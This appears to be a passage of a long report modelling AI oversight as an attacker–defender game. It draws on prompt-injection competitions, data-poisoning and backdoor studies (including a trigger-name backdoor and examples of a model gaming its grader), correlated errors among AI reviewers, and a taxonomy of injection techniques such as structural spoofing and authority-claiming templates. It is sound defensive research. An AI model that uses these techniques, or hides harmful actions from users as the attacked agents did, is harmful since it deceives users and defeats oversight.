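The overseer might not have to find every poisoned document, because the attack failed with 100. Removing 150 of the 250 could be enough, but a person reading at random would have to cover 60% of the data to do that. An automated filter can check everything, and even an imperfect one forces the attacker to plant more documents. If the attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of them and 25,000 when it removes 99%. A filter's hit rate therefore matters much more than the number of documents that experts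 read, provided the attacker cannot write documents that the filter always misses.

The experiments tested simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching languages. A backdoor that makes an agent carry out a complicated task might need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full training that developers give a commercial model, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Kim and colleagues are less cautious in their 2026 proposal for security games, citing work in which the effects of pretraining attacks persisted.

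The same proposal gives the amount of preference data an attacker must corrupt as a share, 1–5%, rather than a number of examples. If a fixed share is necessary, collecting more honest feedback forces the attacker to corrupt more examples, whereas adding clean text doesn't protect pretraining in this way. But studies of attacks on later training often report only the share and don't vary the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether the share or the number matters. A developer could find out which matters for its own feedback by repeating the attack with data sets of different sizes.

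### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

Language models can read far more than experts can, and an overseer can run several of them on the same item. The benefit depends on whether they miss different attacks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both miss the same item is

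p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one reviewer misses 10% of attacks and the other 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their errors are independent. In the worst case, the better reviewer adds everything and the other adds nothing, so they miss 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, they miss 2.1%, about four times the independent figure.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models to judge whether statements were true and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. With one type, both classifiers in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when their models came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Choosing a more accurate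 reviewer mattered more than choosing one from another company.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

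Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k reviewers with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of questions. Ambiguous sentences may explain some of the models' shared errors, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from nine votes on the main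 set.

A model that checks its own work can miss its own mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that converted old code to a newer version of the language and then reviewed the result. The models caught about 68% of the silent changes in the code's behavior, but one model approved every silent change it had made. In some cases, that model correctly explained the difference between the language versions that had broken the code, then concluded that nothing had changed.

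Adding a second model as a reviewer can catch more errors, although it is hard to say why. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But using both models did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

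These studies measured ordinary mistakes. The correlations may be higher for attacks, because an attacker can deliberately look for content that fools several models at once. The attacker's 21% chance of getting past four layers of checks depended on the layers failing independently. That assumption would be unjustified for four language models in a row, even if each came from a different company.

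## Whether channels are independent in a trained model

In the running example, each channel is a separate contest. Effort spent on retrieved documents protects only that channel, and an attack that works through documents gives the attacker no advantage in tool outputs or memory.

In an AI system, all the channels feed the same model, which processes web pages, tool outputs, saved notes and the user's messages as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, but the model has to learn to keep the parts separate. If it handles a certain kind of planted instruction badly in one channel, it may do so in the others.

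*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites evidence that models do not reliably keep track of where text came from. When planted text imitates a user's style, a model can internally represent it as the user's words, even if the text is inside tool-output markers. The more this happens, the more likely the attack is to succeed. An attacker who has learned to imitate users in one channel might therefore be able to do the same in others.

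The overseer's effort may carry over between channels too. Training a model to ignore commands in emails may also make it safer when it reads web pages. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over on each side.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

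Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through an ordinary task. The participant could write one piece of content that the agent would read next, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it.

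The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite these low rates, participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round), and Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

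The researchers looked for reusable attacks by grouping successful ones with similar text. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 of the 13 models. They all presented the conversation as a simulation in which the planted text had special authority. One participant wrote all 63, changing only a few words to fit each scenario. In the Colonel Blotto game, an attacker has to commit separate resources to every contest, but this participant reused most of the work from one attack in the others.

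Few attacks were this reusable. The researchers found five groups, with 117 attacks in total, that spanned at least three scenarios. The template's group covered 21, and the other four covered between three and eight. Most successful attacks either were specific to one scenario or reused an idea in wording too different for the comparison to detect. The count of 21 includes only successful attacks, so it does not show how often the template worked when someone tried it.

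The scenarios are also not the same as channels, because while some differed in where the planted text appeared, others differed mainly in the agent's task. In all of them, the text reached the agent while it was working, so the competition provides no evidence about whether an attack on training data makes attacks through any other channel easier.

### Transfer between models

The researchers then tested 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model worked on many other models, but those that had succeeded against a vulnerable model rarely worked on robust ones.

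| Attacks that had beaten | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The first row is even more striking because attacks often fail when repeated on the model they originally beat. For the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks succeeded 50% of the time or somewhat more. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 therefore worked on other models about as reliably as many attacks worked a second time on their original target.

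However, that row is based on only 44 attacks. Even if the attacks were unrelated, a measured rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. They may well be related, since a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. The transfer rates fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. An attack good enough to beat the best-defended model may be good enough to beat the others, even if each model fails for a different reason.

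An attacker can practise as often as he likes on an openly available model running on his own computer, but attacks that beat such a model seldom worked on the most robust ones. A company that runs several models is more exposed to attack than one that runs only a highly robust model, because an attacker who beats its most robust model can probably use the same attack on the rest.

An earlier competition on the same platform showed a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios over a month in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every kind of attack tested succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on robust models were again the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer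 tended to share weaknesses. The researchers warned that different AI systems might fail together.

In this competition, one reusable template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Gemini models of the time, and in 33% on two models from other companies. Those models are now old, but the figures include failures, so they are a better measure of reuse than a count of successes.

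### Differences between settings

Attacks can succeed far more often through one channel than another, even when both channels share the same weights. In the 2025 competition, attacks through content from third parties succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation.

The differences were smaller in the 2026 competition. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The order varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%) as when calling tools (8.9%).

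The most successful methods also varied by setting. Dziemian and colleagues sorted attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each setting, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. They expected this, because attackers usually want different things from a coding agent and a shopping agent. An attacker who changes settings may therefore need new methods, which supports the game's assumption that the contests are separate.

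This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants chose which strategies to try and in which settings. Across all settings, the most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. A strategy that was not among the best in a new setting could still work there.

Dziemian and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers. The organisers asked developers to turn off extra filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. During the competition, each attack was tested only once per model. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Real attackers also copy successful methods, so this adaptation matters more for comparing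 models than for planning a defence.

Together, the two competitions suggest that run-time channels are partly linked. An attacker can reuse some, but not all, of his work on one channel to attack another.

### Results for current models

The models in both competitions are at least a generation old, and newer ones resist these attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 browser-agent scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July.

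In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published tests of four adaptive automated attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5. The most successful attacker succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a model whose weights anyone can download, three attackers each succeeded in 14 to 16 of the 41 scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. They also cite a Google DeepMind test in which an attacker with 150 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios.

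Low success rates do not show that channels have become independent. If a model's few remaining weaknesses are general, successful attacks will be rare, but each may work through several channels. The absence of failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios is also not strong evidence that channels differ. If the scenarios are independent, that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 2.3%, slightly above Opus 5's rate on the more general test.

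### Defences that affect one another

Defending one channel can weaken another. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September 2026. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the conversation.

The released model also has this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test run for the card, but was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the situation as pasted text and gives everyday examples, such as an employee who pastes an email or a grant application into a chat and asks for a summary.

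Software that fetches a web page for the model labels the page as a tool result, but pasted text arrives inside the user's own message. The model may have learned to distrust the label rather than to recognise commands that the user did not write. It would then resist a command in a tool result and obey the same command in pasted text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to mark pasted text in user messages, which gives the model some of the information that a tool-result label provides.

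An overseer that tested only tool results and web pages would have recorded an improvement and missed the new weakness. The basic Colonel Blotto game cannot represent this, because in that game effort on one channel never lowers the protection of another. Digital Matters looked for a figure for the size of the effect and did not find one, so the case shows that defences can interfere with each other but not whether the loss outweighs the gain.

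Training against too few kinds of attack can do similar harm. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks, most of them built on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Other defences may protect several channels at once. A rule that stops an agent from making payments without approval applies whether the instruction to pay came from a web page or from memory. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had beaten Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them against three systems of this general type, which add controls around the model. In 351 scenarios, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked. The attacks had not been adapted to the new defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The defences also reduced the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32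 percentage points.

### Backdoors that join two channels

A backdoor links training data to the content that a model reads later. An attacker who plants one in the training data still has to get the trigger into a user message, a document or some other run-time channel, and neither step does much harm without the other.

This barely helps the overseer in the running example, even though it can stop the attack at either step. The attacker takes each channel 70% of the time. If the results on different channels are independent, he has a 97.3% chance of taking at least one of the three run-time channels. His chance of taking both training data and at least one run-time channel is therefore 68%, compared with 70% for training data alone. The trigger can also be an ordinary word, so it may not even need to get past a reviewer.

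In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They used the name Michael as the trigger in most of their experiments. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German, and a new copy of the model trained on them never answered in German.

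The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists that the original model had written for people with other names, or no name, without the instruction about German. Adding these to the 5,000 apparently harmless examples created a backdoor. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

The effect also appeared in other experiments. In one, Clarke and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds, which can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that graded its work, under an instruction to care only about passing. The last used a small image classifier, with a white patch as the trigger. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

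| Experiment | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German (Gemma-3-4b) | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century style (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other digits read as 7 (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training does not explain the difference. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, it still gave no answers in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, the rate was at most 4%. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in the German experiment it disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger. Clean data was not always necessary, since Gemma-3-4b reached 74% in one run with 100,000 training examples, all of them poisoned.

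Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as writing a list of numbers, and the trigger, so either could be linked to the unwanted behaviour. Training tends to favour the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. If the training data also includes clean examples, which show the same task without the behaviour, the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead, and a trigger can appear in any conversation.

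For example, suppose a regression has to predict a value of 1 from two inputs that always occur together, a task signal of size 3 and a trigger signal of size 1. Many pairs of weights fit the data, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the prediction and the trigger for 0.1. If we add clean examples in which the task signal appears alone and the correct value is 0, the only weights that fit all the data are 0 for the task and 1 for the trigger, so the trigger accounts for the whole prediction.

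An overseer that checks a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. It would have to test the batch together with the rest of the data. Clean data may also help an attack, contrary to the usual expectation that it weakens poison or at least does no harm. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, adding far more clean data barely changed the number of poisoned documents an attack needed, whereas here clean data made the attack work. An attacker might not have to supply the clean examples, because a developer's own data could provide the contrast.

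These experiments used small models, and misaligned answers increased much less than German ones did. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be in the full training of a leading commercial model.

### What reusable effort does to the overseer's share

The following calculation is original and no experiment has tested it. It uses the running example, in which the overseer has 60 units and the attacker has 100, and counts effort on one channel in full on all four. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

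Suppose first that only the attacker's effort is reusable. He draws an amount between 0 and 200, which averages 100, and the full amount counts on every channel. Each unit that the overseer puts on a channel adds 1/200 to the chance of holding it. With 60 units, the overseer therefore holds 0.3 channels on average, or 7.5% of the total value, instead of 30%.

If the overseer can reuse its effort across channels but the attacker can't, the overseer can pick an amount uniformly at random between 0 and 120, which averages 60, and use it on every channel. Each of the attacker's units then adds at most 1/120 to the chance of taking one channel. The attacker's 100 units take 0.83 channels on average, which leaves the overseer with 79% of the channels.

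If both sides can reuse their effort, the four contests become one. The overseer's average share returns to 30%, but the overseer now wins all four contests 30% of the time and loses all four the other 70%.

| Whose effort counts on every channel | Overseer's share | Share with hard limits | Chance of holding all four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 30% | 30% | 7.5% |
| The attacker's | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
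| The overseer's | 79% | 75% | 30% |
| Both sides' | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The last column is for an overseer that fails if any channel is breached, again with budgets that hold on average. Reusable attacks do not hurt this overseer, because its opponent was already concentrating on one channel at a time. But reusable defences raise its chance of holding every channel from 7.5% to 30%.

Hard limits matter more here than in the original game. If the attacker can use 100 units everywhere at once and the overseer can never use more than 60, the overseer loses every channel, even if its effort is also reusable. Under a hard limit, an overseer facing reusable attacks can gain more from being able to concentrate its capacity on a few days than from any way of dividing a fixed daily amount.

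In practice, only part of each side's effort on one channel is likely to carry over to the others. If a unit spent on one channel counts as t units on each of the others, then with n channels a side's budget is effectively multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)t. The General Lotto formula then gives the overseer's share.

| Effort that carries over to each other channel | Share if only the attacker's does | Share if only the overseer's does |
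|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 23% | 39% |
| 25% | 17% | 52% |
| 50% | 12% | 67% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 79% |

If the same percentage carries over for both sides, the overseer's share stays at 30%. So on average, links between channels hurt the overseer only when attacks carry over more than defences do.

The transfer rates from the competitions cannot fill in this table because they measure the chance that a finished attack works on another model. The entries should be the share of an attacker's work on one channel that he would not have to repeat on another channel.

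### What a linked model would need to know

Researchers have already solved versions of the Colonel Blotto game with linked contests, so dependence between channels doesn't by itself show that the game can't represent a trained model. One example is the version with Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's flexible experts, who worked on documents at 80% of their effectiveness on memory. Games played on networks are another. However, the linked versions need information that overseers don't yet have, and their existence doesn't make the original 30% correct.

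Effort on documents may help with memory more than effort on memory helps with documents, so each pair of channels needs two figures, one for each direction. A full model of four channels therefore needs 12 figures for the attacker and another 12 for the overseer. Some of the overseer's may be negative, as with Opus 5.5. The formula for partial carry-over covers only positive effects, so a model with negative ones would need its own solution.

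The model would also have to include harm that occurs only when manipulations are combined, as with a backdoor and its trigger. An overseer that cannot survive even one breach would need to know how often channels fail together.

An overseer could measure some of this by adapting the transfer experiment from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The overseer would take attacks that had worked through documents, place the same text in tool outputs, memory and pasted messages, and run each version many times on one model. Repeating the attacks through documents would give the baseline success rate. To estimate the attacker's effort, testers would also have to record how long they took to adapt the attacks that failed. The overseer would also test every channel before and after each defensive change, including the channels that the change was not meant to affect.

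These measurements would not stay accurate for long. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5, and the new model was more vulnerable to pasted text. An overseer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

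## Whether the list of attacks can be fixed in advance

The running example has four channels, and the pasted text that Claude Opus 5.5 handles badly arrives through none of them. An overseer that divided all its oversight among the four would have left that weakness unchecked. The Colonel Blotto game assumes that both sides know every battlefield in advance, so a division based on it gives no oversight to any channel missing from the overseer's list.

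The overseer needs to list both the routes an attack can take (channels) and the ways of constructing an attack regardless of route (techniques). An engineer can list most of the channels, because text reaches a model only when software puts it there. But nobody can list every attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different 50-token texts. Grouping these texts into techniques shortens the list, but an attacker can still invent a new technique.

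### How the list of channels grows

An agent gains channels as its developers give it more to do. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) lists email, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats as places where an agent can encounter planted instructions, and notes that existing tests often cover only a few of them. A new tool can add two channels, because the model reads the tool's description as well as its output, and memory adds another. The number of links between agents grows fastest. For example, ten agents that can all message one another have 90 one-way links.

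Some attacks are possible only when applications are used together. *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated search for attacks on agents that use websites, found 44 distinct attacks, three of which crossed from one web application to another. An overseer that checked each application separately could miss those three.

Other attacks do not fit the usual categories. Willison (2026) discusses an attack in which a coding agent never obeyed any instruction from the malicious website. He agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". One of the agent's safeguards made matters worse by letting a malicious program start and then blocking the command to stop it. A list of ways to give a model orders through planted text would not have included this attack.

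Game theorists have studied contests in which players can add battlefields, sometimes at a cost, according to *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021). An overseer has a harder problem if the attacker knows about a channel the overseer has missed.

### What an unlisted channel costs

Suppose the running example has a fifth channel, also worth 1, that the overseer has not listed. The overseer follows its usual plan and holds an average of 1.2 of the four listed channels. The attacker takes the fifth with almost no effort, so the overseer's share falls from 30% to 1.2/5, or 24%. If a single breach defeats the overseer, the overseer's chance of success falls from 7.5% to zero.

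The table compares this outcome with the one Paarporn and Marden's formulas give for an overseer that knows about all five channels. The attacker has 100 units in every case.

| Overseer's budget | Share, fifth channel unlisted | Share, all five listed | Chance of holding all five, fifth unlisted | Chance of holding all five, all listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24% | 30% | 0% | 6% |
| 500 | 72% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
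| 2,000 | 78% | 97.5% | 0% | 87.5% |

A larger budget cannot fully make up for the missing channel. When losses add up, the overseer's share never exceeds 80%, and under the weakest-link objective extra spending achieves nothing until the overseer finds the fifth channel. An overseer with 60 units holds an average of 1.2 channels before finding it and 1.5 after. Holding 1.5 without finding it would take 75 units, so in this example completing the list has the same effect as adding a quarter more review capacity.

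A technique that the overseer's checks cannot recognise may be worse than a missing channel, because the attacker may be able to use it on every channel. One participant's template worked in 21 of 41 competition scenarios. If a technique gets past the checks on all four channels, the overseer holds nothing under either objective.

### A map of techniques

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how an attacker constructs the text, regardless of the channel or the attacker's goal. They supposed that the attacker's request was fixed and asked which other parts of the text he could change to make a model comply, rather than starting by sorting known attacks into groups.

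PIAtlas builds its list of attacks by describing a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation and chooses a form of response. This is a simplified account of how models behave, not a description of their internal workings. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas has one class of attack for each part. The six classes divide into 34 techniques, each a different way of changing that part of the text, and the techniques divide into 131 more specific forms.

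Damianakis and Psounis then used a language model to label 8,663 attack templates, which are attack texts without the specific request. Of these, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
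|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason for complying | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or setting | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

Four common benchmarks for evaluating defences of AI agents (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each cover only two to four of the six classes. None contains a template that uses scenario framing. A defence that scores well on one of these benchmarks may offer no protection against the classes that benchmark omits. Some other collections are broader, and two small ones contain injections from all six classes.

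The competition column shows what people tried against one defended assistant, which may differ from what works. Only about 2% of distinct entries in this competition and another achieved their goal. Still, obfuscation was about 13 times as common in the competition column as in the benchmarks, so the benchmarks are a poor sample of the attacks a defended system will face.

PIAtlas also deliberately covers only text that reaches a finished model, so an overseer would need a separate list for data poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis applied PIAtlas to 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the decisive factor was how the text reached the model or stayed hidden from people. An overseer that listed only techniques would have missed that factor.

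### Why a partial test overstates robustness

In their paper on AutoPI, published a month later, Damianakis and Psounis use a short inequality to explain the danger of testing only some classes. Let C be the set of all classes and S the classes that an evaluation tests. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best possible attacker who can use only class c. Then

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c.

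The left side is what the evaluation measures, and the right side is the system's robustness against its worst class. Suppose a system survives 95% of scenarios against one class, 90% against another and 40% against a third. A test of the first two classes gives 90%, and a test of all three gives 40%. Adding a class can lower the result but never raise it.

Even the figure for all the classes can be too high, because a real attacker can switch classes from one scenario to the next. If one class of attack breaks the system in half of the scenarios and another breaks it in the other half, the system survives 50% of scenarios against each class but none against an attacker who uses both.

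The inequality assumes the best possible attacker, and real testing tools are weaker. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could have used the same method, so its search must have missed many attacks that would have worked.

An incomplete list is also a bigger problem for testing than a long one. In Majumdar and Chavan's formula for the number of test rounds, doubling the list from one million attacks to two million adds only about 700 rounds to the original 18,400. But if the testers never try a technique, no number of rounds will find it.

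### Counting techniques as well as successes

AutoPI is an automated attacker that tries to break a system in as many different ways as possible. In each test scenario, a language model writes one injection for each of 132 specific forms in its copy of the PIAtlas list. If an injection fails, the same model diagnoses what went wrong and writes up to three new versions in the same form. Including one standard attack at the start, AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario, and it stops at the first success.

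Damianakis and Psounis measured the results by technique coverage, the share of known techniques for which testing has found at least one working attack. They compared AutoPI with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every form | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
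| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill used two thirds as many techniques as AutoPI's full search but broke about twice as many scenarios. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim to some kind of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to comply. It would be better for measuring how easily someone could break this model, but a developer who fixed only the weaknesses it exposed could leave other techniques untested.

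The percentages compare the attackers using equal compute, but the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs, which favours them. AutoPI has a different advantage, because it builds its attacks from the same list used to measure its coverage. To limit this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label every attack without being told which attacker had written it. Both rivals had more successes than AutoPI's full search, but in samples of 98 successes each, AutoPI still covered the most techniques, an average of 22.9, against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On the 41 scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where there were few successes to compare, both rivals showed more techniques than AutoPI, partly because their attacks combined more of them.

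Low coverage is hard to interpret. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's successful attacks used only nine techniques, but it had broken only six scenarios. A technique may be missing from the successes because the model resists it, because the tool used it badly, or because another technique succeeded first and ended the search. An overseer therefore needs a record of the techniques testers tried as well as those that worked.

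Coverage can also show that a defence has achieved less than its attack success rate suggests. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests with another tool, ASPIRE, in which three defences removed between 7% and 19% of the distinct vulnerabilities. The defence that lowered the attack success rate most removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

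### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Developers also train models on successful attacks, so a narrow collection can leave gaps in the next model's defenses. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study that made a similar comparison. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

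One tool was RL-Hammer, which *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced as a simple way to train a model to write injections. The other, PISmith, works on the same principle.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst of the three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

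The larger collection produced the weaker defence, which the researchers attribute at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early on.

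The test was small enough that chance alone could explain the gap of 20 percentage points, which would have a margin of error of about 21 points with 40 independent tasks for each version. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups, though, which makes chance less likely. The researchers had also chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The result is good evidence against judging a collection by its size, but the evidence that repetition caused the gap is weaker, because the two collections came from different tools and may have differed in more than size and variety.

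The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for succeeding with a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers that kept revising their attacks over about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from varying the attacks.

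*PISmith* (2026) reports that training an attack tool on a wider range of examples raised its first-attempt success rate against one defended model from 87% to 99%.

### How the way of counting changes the answer

An overseer with a list of techniques might want to include them in the game. Suppose the overseer divides each of its four channels into six contests, one for each PIAtlas class, and splits the channel's value equally among them. (PIAtlas does not cover training data, but assume for simplicity that the six classes apply there too.) The game now has 24 contests instead of four.

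| Unit of counting | Contests | Overseer's share | Chance of holding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 4 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Channels and classes | 24 | 30% | 1.25% |
| Channels and techniques | 136 | 30% | 0.22% |
| Channels and specific forms | 524 | 30% | 0.06% |

Dividing the list into specific forms of attack lowers the overseer's chance of holding everything from 7.5% to 1.25%, even though the AI system, the overseer and the attacker haven't changed. An overseer that divided its list this way would conclude that its position was almost hopeless.

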